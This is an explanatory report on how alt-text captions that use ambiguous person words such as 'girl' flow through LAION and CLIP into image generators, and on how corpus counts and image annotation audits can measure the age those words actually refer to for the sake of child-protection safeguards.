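# How Web Captions About People Shape What Image Generators Produce, and Which Prompt Safeguards This Weakens

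## How a website's caption becomes a word that controls a model

A text-to-image generator, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called the prompt. Developers trained neural networks on billions of pictures from the web, each with a caption, which here means any text that accompanies a picture in a training dataset. From these pairs the networks learned which appearances go with words like "woman" and "boy", without any developer writing down what a woman or a boy should look like.

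Most of the captions began as alt text, the short description that a website attaches to an image in its code for screen readers and search engines. The people who wrote it seldom meant to record anyone's age. This matters for person words, the nouns that name someone by sex, age or both, such as woman, man, girl, boy and child. English speakers use some of them loosely. "Girl" can mean a six-year-old or a thirty-year-old colleague, while "boy" is less common for a grown man. Companies that run image generators still rely on such words when they screen prompts to protect children.

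### What alt text is for

The *Images Tutorial* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, says that alt text should convey an image's information or function to someone who cannot see it. A screen reader speaks the text or turns it into Braille, and a search engine can index it. The page's author chooses the wording, and the right wording depends on the page, so even careful alt text describes a picture only partially. W3C gives the example of a bird, whose exact type may deserve a description on a website about birds but only a brief mention on one about parks.

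Careful writers tend to leave age out when they describe pictures of people. Google advises writers to mention demographic details only when the picture's point depends on them, and otherwise to write "person" or a role such as "musician" or "teacher".

Many websites are careless with alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home page images had no alt text. Of the images that did, 10.9% had useless text, such as "blank". Other sites write alt text to improve their search rankings. Google tells site owners that alt text is the most important attribute for giving its search engine information about an image, but warns against stuffing it with keywords. Its example of bad practice is a picture of a puppy with a long string of terms that includes "puppy", "baby dog" and "dog". Stuffing a caption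 with words for people in the same way would label one person with several ages.

### Who writes it

Online shops write a good deal of this alt text. In *Models All The Way Down*, the journalists and artists Buschek and Thorp traced 140 million of the 5.85 billion image-text pairs in LAION-5B, a public dataset, to the shop platform Shopify. Sellers there often write alt text with search rankings in mind. Their captions are about goods, so a word for a person may describe the customer the seller hopes for more than the person in the photograph. Another 72 million pairs came from SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing site that seems to fill in alt text automatically from the words on the slides.

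Photo agencies are the one group that collects ages, but they keep them outside the caption. Adobe runs a large stock-photo marketplace, and its *Artist Field Guide* (2021) suggests optional age brackets as keywords, which should match the release form that the photographed person signed. "Teen" covers 13 to 19, so even the keyword doesn't show whether someone is a minor. One sample photograph in the guide has "Girl working at desk in messy room" in the separate title field, and "teen" appears only among its keywords. If a website reused the title as alt text, "girl" would be the only indication of age. A smaller agency, Stocksy, tells contributors to leave out terms for age and gender because it adds them from the release form.

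Agencies put age in titles when it helps to sell the picture. Adobe's *Tips for effective titles and keywords* includes the example title "Senior woman flexing her muscles on beach" and urges contributors to "think like a buyer". A title may omit age only because the photographer did not expect buyers to search for it.

Newsrooms have the strictest rules about words for people. According to the editor van Emden (2011), the Associated Press allows "girl" only up to the eighteenth birthday. A journalism textbook from NC State University sets the same limit and bans "sorority girl" outside quotations, which would be unnecessary if writers already followed the age rule. But news captions rarely need to give an age. The Associated Press formula in Revolutions in Communication's *Write a caption* requires the people's names, the action, the place and the date. Baruch College's class notes for student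 reporters, *Caption Writing and Constructing Your Photo Essays in Medium* (2021), list age as a detail to include only "if relevant".

Fans, hobbyists and other private users have no style guide. Many of their captions come through Pinterest, a site where people collect and share pictures. Pinterest accounts for nearly 155 million pairs in LAION-5B, or about one in forty. It builds the captions on its pages from alt text, and Buschek and Thorp report that users learned to write alt text before posting. Someone who posts a picture of a favourite singer will probably use whatever word other fans use.

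### From web page to dataset

Commercial developers mostly keep their training data secret. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes its datasets, so outsiders can check them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the LAION family as the most common open replacement for the unpublished data that OpenAI used.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the largest of these datasets. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent snapshots each hold around 3 billion pages. Their software searched the pages' code for images with alt text and saved each image's address together with that text. It kept none of the surrounding prose, such as a biography that gives the date of birth of the woman in the photograph, or a shop page's list of the sizes in which a coat is sold.

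The software then sorted the captions by language, downloaded the images, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. That left about 50 billion pairs, many of them junk.

To find the usable ones, the team scored every pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, I, and the text into another, T, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two:

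cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

The value approaches 1 when the two lists point the same way and falls to around 0 when they are unrelated. Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the data and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. *LAION-400M* (2021) reports that the team chose a threshold of 0.3 for the smaller predecessor dataset after looking at examples. Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising the LAION-5B thresholds by just 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs.

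This procedure doesn't test whether an age word is accurate. CLIP learned from web captions, so if websites often use "girl" to caption pictures of grown women, CLIP should have learned to associate the two, and a new image-caption pair of that kind should pass. The filter therefore probably preserves the ways people are described on the web, at least the common ones.

The filter may also change which people are pictured with a word and who wrote the captions. Hong and colleagues audited the same kind of filter on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, where the standard setting keeps the best-scoring 30%. The filter removed data they linked to older women and to younger men at higher rates. It kept pairs from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites at much higher rates than average, which would give professional captioners more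 weight than they have on the web. Hong and colleagues think their findings may extend to LAION, whose builders filtered in a similar way, but they did not measure it there.

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images in LAION-5B as child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-caption pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes this version. The captions in Re-LAION-5B are still alt text.

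### From dataset to generator

An image generator needs a text encoder to turn a prompt into the numbers that steer the image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder unchanged.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training works on batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, any image could in principle belong to any text, which makes more than a billion possible pairings, and only 32,768 of them are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that real pairs get a high cosine similarity and all the others a low one. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and text j, the model's probability that image i belongs with its own text is

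p(i) = exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)

where τ is a number, also learned, that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad. Training pushes this probability up, and does the same in the other direction, from text to image.

The team first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because people write such varied things next to pictures, so the team switched to matching each whole caption with its picture. Training therefore never gives the encoder a correct answer for the word "girl" alone, and the encoder only has to place whole captions close to their pictures. If captions containing "girl" appeared with both children and adults, the numbers that represent the word will reflect both.

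Developers train the generator separately. For a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, they add random noise to a training picture and train a network to remove it, using the encoded caption as a guide. After enough repetitions, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture that matches a new prompt. Schuhmann and colleagues list the English part of LAION-5B among Stable Diffusion's training data, along with subsets of high-resolution and attractive images. Many newer generators use a large language model as the text encoder. Developers now often add synthetic captions written by a vision-language model, but Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, found that CLIP performed best when trained on both synthetic captions and alt text.

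The generator learns roughly how likely each picture is for a given caption. Each run starts from different noise and draws a different picture from that probability distribution. Over many runs, a person word in a prompt therefore produces a mixture of the kinds of picture it accompanied on the web, in approximately their original proportions.

Without measurements, one can say only that a word in a prompt produces something like the pictures it captioned in the training data. Developers usually make the model follow the prompt more strongly, which favours typical pictures over rare ones, and they often finish training on images that people found appealing. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also points out that alt text describes a whole image, so a caption containing "girl" may belong to a photograph that also shows her mother, without indicating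 which person is the girl. Still, the link between data and output is strong enough to measure. In the same paper, simple co-occurrence in the training data could explain 60–70% of the gender bias in two models.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 captions contain the word "girl", and someone has established the real age of the person in each picture.

| Captions that contain | Total | Adults | Children | Share of adults |
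|---|---|---|---|---|
| "girl" | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| "girl" and "marathon" | 50 | 46 | 4 | 92% |
| "girl" and "playground" | 80 | 4 | 76 | 5% |

If a generator reproduced these shares exactly, 60 of every 100 pictures for "girl" alone would show an adult. Adding "marathon" to the prompt would raise that number to 92, and adding "playground" would lower it to 5. Neither added word names a person or states an age. Each changes the result because it is more common in captions of one group than of the other.

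The size of the shift follows from Bayes' rule. Before any word is added, the odds of adult to child are 600 to 400, or 1.5. "Marathon" occurs in 46 of the 600 adult captions (7.7%) and 4 of the 400 child captions (1%), so it is about 7.7 times as common in the adult captions. Multiplying 1.5 by 7.7 gives odds of about 11.5 to 1, which is the 92% in the table. "Playground" occurs in 0.7% of adult captions and 19% of child captions, so it lowers the odds to about 1 to 19.

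Real models can respond to combinations of words that never occurred together in training, because the text encoder gives similar texts similar numbers. They do not look up captions and count them. Alt text does not contain the ages of the people pictured, so an auditor usually has to work with apparent age, meaning how old a person looks to a viewer or a classifier. Apparent age is least certain for people near eighteen.

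### Safeguards that work from the prompt

A prompt-level safeguard acts on the words of a request before any image exists. The simplest kind is a word list, which blocks prompts that contain certain terms or combinations of terms. A prompt classifier is a model that scores the request as a whole. Some operators add a negative prompt, which is text that steers the generator away from whatever it describes. Others put a language model in front of the generator and give it written rules about which requests to refuse or reword. An output classifier instead checks the finished image to determine whether the user may see it.

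Every kind of prompt-level safeguard needs some way to tell whether a request concerns a child, and person words are an obvious place to look. In the invented data, a safeguard that always took "girl" to mean a child would misclassify about 60% of the captions, and about 92% of those that mention a marathon. These errors would interfere with ordinary requests about grown women. A safeguard that always took the word to mean an adult would misclassify about 40% of the captions, and 95% of those that mention a playground, leaving children without the protection the operator intended. Considering the surrounding words helps only as far as the safeguard and the generator respond to them in the same way, and developers often build the two separately and train them on different text. It is therefore unclear how well a prompt-level safeguard can protect children when it depends on a word with no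 fixed age meaning.

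## Counting how people are named in text

Corpus linguists search large collections of text, called corpora, for patterns in language. They have counted words such as "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man" for decades, and their methods can help an auditor estimate how often such a word refers to an adult in a set of captions. They usually choose the texts, count the words, read a sample of their uses, and find out which other words occur nearby. They then sort the uses by the age of the person described and have a second person repeat the sorting.

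### Choosing texts and counting words

Comparisons between periods or countries need corpora with the same mix of genres. Otherwise a word may seem to become more common only because the later corpus has more novels. Baker (2010), in *Will Ms ever be as frequent as Mr?*, compared a million words of British writing from each of 1931, 1961, 1991 and 2006, sampling press reports, fiction, general prose and learned writing in the same way each time. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, Baker found that "men" and "women" had converged in frequency, while the singular "man" was still more common than "woman". Matched corpora can still mislead. Holmes, in *Inferring language change from computer corpora*, tracked sexist usage in New Zealand English over 25 years and warned that the method is less simple than it looks.

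The obvious corpus to study for an image generator is the captions it learned from. Books, newspapers and lectures give a reader more context than captions do, so they are useful for learning how English speakers use a word. But none of the corpora in this section consists of alt text, so an auditor should not assume that their percentages apply to captions.

Corpora also differ in size, so linguists convert counts into rates per million words. *A Corpus Analysis of Girl and Boy in Spoken Academic English* (Horton, 2018) uses two collections of university speech. MICASE, from the University of Michigan, has about 1.8 million words, and BASE, from the British universities of Warwick and Reading, has about 1.6 million. "Girl" and "girls" together occurred 231 times in MICASE and 84 times in BASE, or about 128 and 53 times per million words.

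Most of that gap comes from two events in MICASE, a women's studies lecture and a panel on women in science, rather than from differences between American and British English. These events supplied 113 of the 231 occurrences, and without them the rate falls to about 66 per million. They also distort the comparison with boys. "Girls" occurred 142 times in MICASE and "boys" 53 times, but leaving the events out changes the counts to 45 and 49. Horton's conclusion that "girls" was three times as common as "boys" therefore fits only the raw counts. About half of the 77 occurrences of the singular "boy" were exclamations such as "oh boy", which don't refer to anyone.

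A shop that repeats one product caption thousands of times could distort a caption count just as badly. An auditor should therefore count how many websites use a word as well as how many captions contain it.

### Reading the lines

A concordance lists each occurrence of a word on its own line, with a few words of context on either side. Common words produce too many lines to read, so researchers take a sample. Gesuato (2003), in *The company women and men keep*, used four parts of the Cobuild corpus, made up of American books, British books and two sets of journalism. To study the adjectives before "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy", she read 100 lines for each word, which the software picked at regular intervals. A sample of that size can reveal only large differences. If half the lines in a random sample of 100 have some feature, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

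Reading a text reveals details that counting words misses. In one MICASE discussion, a student mentions "girl professors" and the next speaker talks about "male professors", but nobody says "boy professors". Only the word "professors" indicates that the people called girls are adults.

Reading the lines also shows which ones to exclude. Lancaster University's *Corpora and Sociolinguistics* cites Holmes's warning about counting sexist suffixes. A writer who chooses "policewoman" could have chosen "police officer", but "Duchess of York" has no neutral alternative, so its "-ess" is not evidence of bias. An audit of age words would need similar exclusions, such as brand names that contain "girl".

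### Measuring which words occur together

A collocate is a word that appears near another word more often than chance would predict. In running text, "near" often means within four or five words. Captions are so short that any two words in the same caption can count as near each other.

The standard measure of how strongly two words attract each other is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For words x and y it is

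PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x) is the share of captions that contain x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the words were independent, p(x, y) would equal p(x) times p(y), and the PMI would be 0. Each additional point means that the pair is twice as common relative to chance. A negative value means that the words occur together less often than chance predicts.

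The invented example from the previous section had 1,000 captions with the word "girl", of which 50 also contained "marathon" and 80 contained "playground". Suppose these come from a dataset of 100,000 captions.

| Word | Captions with the word | Also with "girl" | Expected by chance | PMI with "girl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "marathon" | 500 | 50 | 5 | 3.3 |
| "playground" | 400 | 80 | 4 | 4.3 |
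| "outdoors" | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| a misspelt place name | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 6.6 |

"Girl" appears in 1% of all captions, so by chance it would appear in 5 of the 500 captions that mention a marathon. It actually appears in 50, ten times as many, and log₂ 10 is about 3.3.

The last row shows PMI's best-known weakness. A misspelling that occurs only once, in a caption that happens to contain "girl", gets the highest score in the table. Researchers usually set a minimum frequency or add a measure that accounts for the amount of evidence, such as the t-score. The t-score is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of the observed count. It gives "playground" 8.5, "marathon" 6.4 and the misspelling only 1.0. Taylor stresses in *Similarity* that researchers must use the same measure for all the corpora they compare. She also argues that they neglect what two sets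 of texts have in common.

A high PMI doesn't indicate a person's age. In the invented data, "marathon" and "playground" both have a high PMI with "girl", although "marathon" appeared mostly with adults and "playground" mostly with children.

Gesuato listed the 50 most significant collocates of each word. "Girl" and "boy" shared several that suggest childhood, including "little", "baby" and "teenage", but only the list for "girl" had "married", "lover" and "pregnant". Gesuato suggests that writers may think adult relationships a suitable topic even for young females, or may be calling grown women girls. Her lines are consistent with both explanations. One concerns pregnancies before the age of 18, and another a Romanian girl of unstated age married to a local man. So the three collocates are a reason to suspect that some uses of "girl" refer to adults, but a poor basis for estimating how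 many.

In the samples of adjectives, words for beauty went with "girl" four times as often as with "boy". But she reports only one such word for "boy", a single use of "pretty", so a few more lines could have changed the ratio a good deal. The difference also depends on whether the noun is singular or plural. After "girl's", about 26% of lines concerned love, sexuality or clothing, against 3% after "boy's". In the plural, beauty, love and sex came up in about 10% of lines for girls and in none for boys. An auditor who merges "girl" with "girls" would miss this.

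Gesuato also concluded that writers tend to present women and girls as passive. Of 100 lines that began with "girl who", 79 described someone who experienced something or had something done to her. The linguist Kjellmer had tested a similar idea on British and American corpora but, according to Lancaster University, found that "man" and "woman" were subjects and objects of verbs in similar proportions. The two results are compatible because Kjellmer counted grammatical roles, while Gesuato sorted lines by meaning. For example, Gesuato counted a girl "who was always enthusiastic" as an experiencer, although "who" is grammatically the subject. Sorting by meaning requires choices like this, which affect the totals.

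### Sorting the uses by age

To measure age, a coder reads each line and labels the person an adult, a minor or undecidable. The coder first needs written rules, most importantly a cut-off age. Style guides disagree on when to stop using "girl". The Associated Press allows it until a person turns 18, while the Women's Media Center's *girl (referring to a woman)* reserves it for pre-teens, or at most for those 15 and under. For child protection, the cut-off has to be 18, even if a style guide sets a lower age for "girl".

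The rules should also specify what counts as evidence of age. A stated age is conclusive. Gesuato found that an age followed the singular "girl of" or "boy of", as in "a girl of four", in all but four cases. The plurals "girls of" and "boys of" were less dependable because they could also introduce a place or a group. Most uses of these words don't come with an age. A job title such as "professor" is strong evidence of adulthood, marriage is weaker evidence, and an adjective like "pretty" should not count at all.

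The best-known study of this kind is by Sigley and Holmes (2002), who examined corpora of about a million words each from New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom. Horton reports that they found "girl" three times as likely as "boy" to refer to an adult, and that "young girl" usually meant a teenager or a woman in her twenties, whereas "young boy" never meant a man. Horton looked for the same use of "young girl" in two corpora of university speech and found none in BASE and very few cases in MICASE.

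"Three times as likely" could mean that 6% of girls and 2% of boys in the texts were adults, or 60% and 20%. An audit needs the shares themselves, and the undecidable lines make these hard to pin down. Suppose a coder reads 200 captions with "girl" and labels 70 adult, 60 minor and 70 undecidable. Leaving out the undecidable captions gives an adult share of 70 out of 130, or 54%. The share would be 35% if all the undecidable girls were children and 70% if all were adults. Reporting only the 54% assumes that the unclear captions contain the same share of adults as the clear ones. There's little reason to expect this, as writers may well mention an age more often when the person is a child.

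A second coder then labels the same lines without seeing the first coder's answers. Raw agreement flatters the coders, who would agree on some lines by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of lines on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 lines, so pₒ is 0.80. One used the labels adult, minor and undecidable 40, 30 and 30 times, and the other used them 35, 30 and 35 times. Then pₑ is 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.35, or about 0.34, and kappa is about 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

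Low agreement between coders usually means the rules are vague, but high agreement is less informative. Two coders who both assume that any married girl is an adult will agree, and both may be wrong. Neither Gesuato nor Horton reports a second coder, which is another reason to treat their finer percentages as rough.

### Boys, guys and a survey

Nearly all of this work pairs "girl" with "boy", which may be the wrong pair for adults. In MICASE, "guys" occurred 823 times. Of these, 649 were in the phrase "you guys", which lecturers say to a whole class, but the other 174 are still more than three times the number for "boys". Horton noticed that speakers often contrast "girls" with "guys", as when a student says that girls are more likely than guys to finish the work.

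Newer studies of online forums have found the same pattern or chosen which words to study with it in mind. Krendel (2020), in *The men and women, guys and girls of the 'manosphere'*, compared "woman", "girl", "man" and "guy" on an anti-feminist Reddit forum. *The representation of gendered social actors across five manosphere communities on Reddit* covers 10.9 million words from five such groups, where the most frequent words for men and women were "women", "girls", "men" and "guys". These forums are hardly typical of the web, but they suggest that English has a casual word for a grown man, "guy", that doesn't also mean a child, while the casual word for a grown woman is often "girl". Riikonen (2026), in *A Man Grabbed a Female and Robbed her of a Purse*, examines another mismatched pair in American English, "man" and "female".

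A YouGov poll of British opinion doesn't support a common explanation for the difference between "girl" and "boy", which is that calling a woman a girl has become normal, whereas calling a man a boy is an insult. Horton attributes this explanation to Caldas-Coulthard and Moon (2010), among others.

| Who is speaking, and about whom | Britons who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Men calling women "girls" | 58% |
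| Women calling men "boys" | 68% |
| Women calling each other "girls" | 70% |
| Men calling each other "boys" | 72% |

People found it more acceptable to call men "boys" than to call women "girls", by ten percentage points when the speaker was of the other sex and by two when the speaker was of the same sex. Age made more difference than sex did. Men calling women "girls" was acceptable to 70% of people aged 60 and over, but to 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Women aged 18 to 29 were evenly split.

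The survey and corpus results can both be right, because the survey measured what people tolerate rather than what they write. Britons may not mind "boys" for men yet seldom use it, perhaps because "guys" and "lads" are available. The survey question was also about the plural, and "the boys" for a group of friends is friendlier than "boy" for one man. A caption of a single person would need the singular. Still, the survey shows that "girl" is not the only childhood word people accept for adults, so an auditor should test "boy" on adult men as carefully as "girl" on adult women.

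### Diminutives

"Girl" for a grown woman is a gendered diminutive, a form that makes someone sound small or young and that speakers apply unevenly to women and men. In English this is mostly a matter of habit, since the spelling of "girl" does not change when it refers to an adult. Other languages often use a suffix. German forms diminutives with "-chen", which appears in "Mädchen", the ordinary word for a girl, but not in "Junge", the ordinary word for a boy. Spanish adds "-ita" or "-ito" to words for either sex, but the results are not always parallel. "Señorita" is a common form of address for a young or unmarried woman, while "señorito" is no longer the everyday equivalent for a man and can suggest a spoilt one.

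A search for suffixes alone would therefore flag every "Mädchen", although German speakers no longer hear the word as "little maid", and would miss words that have no suffix. Diminutives can also express things other than size. *Gender shift in a Norwegian diminutive construction* uses a 700-million-word corpus of unedited web text and a questionnaire to study phrases such as "ei litta selfie" (a little selfie). It cites the linguist Opsahl's argument that people use such phrases to play down what they post, so that a lack of likes hurts less. A diminutive in the caption of a self-portrait may thus express modesty rather than indicate age.

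Translating an English word list doesn't solve the problem either. Swedish has both "flicka" and "tjej" for what English speakers might call a girl, and Magnusson, who translates "tjej" as "chick", used large corpora to study how the meanings of both words changed over five decades. About 60% of the pairs in LAION-5B are outside its English part, so an audit of the whole dataset would need separate counts for each language and coders who speak it.

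### One word in different genres

The same word can indicate age reliably on one website and hardly at all on another. In an online clothes shop, "girls' coat" normally means a coat in children's sizes, because the shop sells adult sizes under "women". Even there, "girls'" describes the coat's size and only indirectly indicates the age of the person pictured wearing it.

Sport has a similar official vocabulary. In Gesuato's corpus, about 37% of the lines with "women's" named sports events, such as championships and tournaments. Organisers use "women's" and "girls'" to separate age groups, so a competition's name is good evidence of the athletes' age group. A caption about "the girls" celebrating a win is much weaker evidence, since it could equally describe an adult team.

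"Girl" in a stock-photo title is weak evidence too, because photographers choose the words with buyers in mind.

In entertainment, "girl" very often means a grown woman. *Girl Power*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes the novelist Robin Wasserman's list of recent titles about adults, including the memoir *Lab Girl* and the television series *New Girl* and *2 Broke Girls*. When websites caption a poster or cast photograph with the title of such a series, they put "girl" next to a picture of adult actresses. This association can reach a training dataset even if fans of the series never call anyone a girl.

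Newspapers differ in how often they use the word "girl". Caldas-Coulthard and Moon compared *The Sun*, a British tabloid, with four broadsheets, and in Horton's summary the word was three times as common in the tabloid. This fits the idea that tabloids call more women "girls", but frequency alone can't confirm it, because a paper that reports more on children would also use the word more. Both kinds of paper described women by their looks and sexuality, the tabloid more openly.

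Writing for children shows different patterns, so the contrasts that Gesuato found in books and journalism for adults are not a fixed property of the words. Horton describes Macalister's (2011) study of New Zealand's *School Journal*, a magazine for schools, in which boys appeared three times as often as girls until about 1970 and roughly as often by 1999–2000. In *My Girl Old Girl*, Poynter studied British children's fiction from 1930 to 1970 and found no clear polarisation between the collocates of the four basic person words.

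An average over a whole web dataset mixes all of these uses. If most of the dataset's "girl" captions came from film sites, readers would conclude from the average that the word means an adult, which would be badly wrong for captions from schools. It makes more sense to report the adult share for each kind of website, with the number of captions from each.

### What writers leave out

A count only covers what writers chose to mention. People often state an attribute because it is unexpected, which linguists call marking. For example, they say "blue banana" but rarely "yellow banana". *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) tested whether mentions of gender follow the same pattern for occupations in Wikipedia and Reddit. Whether an occupation was typical of one gender affected how often writers mentioned gender, but not in the way marking predicts. Mentions seemed to depend more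 on gender being salient in occupations that women dominate. The effects appeared in both sources and were stronger on Reddit.

If writers mention age just as unevenly, then captions without an age word are not a random sample of people. A photographer may write "girl" for a child because the picture is about childhood, and "runner" for a girl of the same age in a race. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian compared the contexts of words in a huge amount of web text and found that writers use even the neutral word "people" more like "men" than like "women". A caption with the word "person", which Google recommends when age and gender are irrelevant, may therefore still be associated with men.

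Text also cannot show who is in the picture. "Girl with a dog" could accompany a photograph of a child or a thirty-year-old woman, so a careful coder has to label it undecidable. Even a clear caption can mislead. An article about a married "girl" may carry a photograph of her daughter, and a product title may appear beside a model of any age. Annotation studies, in which people or classifiers examine the images themselves, can at least establish how old the people look.

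## Checking the words against the people in the pictures

Looking at the pictures can settle many captions that are unclear from the text alone. The auditor samples captions for each person word, asks people who haven't seen the captions to estimate how old each pictured person looks, and tabulates the age estimates by word.

### Running the audit

The auditor should randomly pick the same number of captions for each word. Otherwise, a common word such as "woman" could fill most of the sample and leave only a few dozen captions with "boy". The auditor should also limit the number of captions from any one website. Web images can be illegal, so before anyone looks at them, software should compare them with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Hong and colleagues suggest the same check to people who build datasets.

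Many photographs show several people, so annotators need to know whom to judge. Keeping only pictures of one person is simple, but it excludes families, teams and school classes. The alternative is to draw a box around each person, collect an age for every box, and only then have someone else read the caption and decide which person it describes.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) annotates people in part of Google's Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million web images with alt text. Software drew boxes around the people it found, and the team discarded boxes that contained nobody, several people or something other than a photograph. That left 35,347 people in 18,889 images. Three paid workers judged each person's age from the cropped box, without the rest of the picture, so that the setting would not influence them. Hiding the caption also matters,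 because an annotator who has just read "girl" may give a woman of twenty a lower age. The audit would then partly check the caption against a judgment that the caption had influenced.

*Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) also used a model to estimate the apparent age of people in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model was trained on 500,000 faces of known age, then on 3,600 faces whose ages people had guessed, with an average of 38 guesses per face. A model can label millions of faces cheaply, but it may make more mistakes on some groups than on others. The paper's gender model was right 91% of the time on a test set and made more errors on young people, old people and those labelled female. An auditor who relies on a model should therefore have people judge some of the same faces.

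The age bands need a boundary at 18. Garcia and colleagues used five bands: baby (0–2), child (3–14), young adult (15–29), adult (30–64) and senior (65 and over). A 16-year-old and a 28-year-old both count as young adults, so these labels can't separate minors from adults.

Annotators should also be free to answer "unknown". If they have to guess the age of someone far away with their back to the camera, the guess will look as reliable in the results as any other answer.

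### How well people agree about age

Fleiss' kappa is the usual measure of agreement among three or more annotators. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over everyone they judged. With three annotators, the share for each person judged is 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if only two agree, and 0 if all three differ.

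In the training images that Garcia and colleagues annotated, all three workers chose the same age band for 48.8% of people, and exactly two did for another 48.4%. Pairs of workers therefore agreed about 65% of the time (pₒ = 0.488 + 0.484/3). The team's reported kappa of 0.44 implies that about 37% of pairs would have agreed by chance. For gender, all three workers agreed on 92.5% of people, and kappa was 0.89.

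Kappa counts all disagreements equally, so confusing a baby with a pensioner lowers it no more than confusing a 29-year-old with a 30-year-old. For person words, the important question is whether someone looks under 18, and an auditor should calculate kappa separately for that question. It also helps to keep each annotator's answer, as Garcia and colleagues did in their released data, because a majority vote gives the same label to an obvious child and to someone whom two annotators placed just under 18 and a third just over.

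### Reading the table

In this invented audit, annotators judged 200 people for each of four words.

| Word in caption | Looks under 18 | Looks 18 or over | Unknown | Adult share of those judged | Lowest and highest possible adult share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "girl" | 90 | 70 | 40 | 44% | 35–55% |
| "boy" | 150 | 20 | 30 | 12% | 10–25% |
| "woman" | 6 | 174 | 20 | 97% | 87–97% |
| "man" | 4 | 176 | 20 | 98% | 88–98% |

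The last column gives the range from counting everyone of unknown age as a minor to counting them all as adults. The ranges for "girl" and "boy" don't overlap, so the unknown ages alone cannot explain the difference between the two words. Sampling error could still move each share by several percentage points.

Each row shows how old people look when their captions contain a given word. A safeguard may instead need to know which words appear in the captions of people who look under 18. Reading down the column gives the wrong answer to that question, because the auditor chose 200 captions for each word regardless of how common the word is.

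Suppose the full dataset has 300,000 captions with "girl" and 900,000 with "woman". Scaling up the rows gives 135,000 minors captioned "girl" (45% of 300,000) and 27,000 captioned "woman" (3% of 900,000). About 17% of these minors are therefore captioned "woman", compared with 6 out of 96, or 6%, in the raw column. Although few "woman" captions accompany minors, the word is common enough to account for many of them. By contrast, scaling lowers the share of adults captioned "girl" from 29% to 12%.

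### The people Open Images missed

Open Images is a Google dataset of about 9 million photographs. Its labels come from image classifiers and paid annotators, so they can't show how websites use words, but they do show that people have trouble applying "girl" and "woman" even when looking at the picture.

Google used a classifier to propose labels for each image, and annotators accepted or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes around the objects, using only the most specific labels that the first group had accepted. "Man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" are more specific than "person". If a training image had the labels "person" and "woman", annotators boxed the women and left any men unboxed.

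In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) describe how age words made this worse. For one photograph of two people, the classifier proposed "girl", and an annotator rejected it. The label "woman" had not been proposed, so only the man got a box. For another photograph, the first annotator accepted "girl", but the annotator who drew the boxes applied it to just two of several people of similar age.

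The team took a random sample of 100,000 images that had at least one of the five person labels. New annotators drew a box around everyone they could see and only afterwards recorded each person's apparent gender and age range. About 30% of the images gained boxes for people the earlier process had missed, and the number of boxes rose from 357,870 to 454,331.

Schumann and colleagues noticed that disagreements about age caused more missed boxes in images with boxes for "girl" or "woman" than in images with "boy" or "man". They suggest this may be because "girl" can describe a female of any age, while "boy" typically means a child or adolescent. Two annotators could therefore disagree about whether "girl" applies to the same young woman. The team did not test this explanation, for example by asking annotators how they understood the word.

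### Normalised PMI

To measure the pattern, the team used normalised pointwise mutual information, or nPMI. It divides PMI by the highest value that PMI could reach for a pair of that frequency:

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log p(x, y))

nPMI is 1 if two things only ever occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. Normalising reduces PMI's bias towards rare pairs. In the previous section's invented captions, a misspelling that occurred once had a PMI of 6.6 with "girl", compared with 4.3 for "playground". Its nPMI is 0.40, slightly below the 0.42 for "playground", but this is still far too high for a word that appears in only one caption.

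Schumann and colleagues calculated how strongly each new label was associated with images with missing boxes, and subtracted its association with images with none missing.

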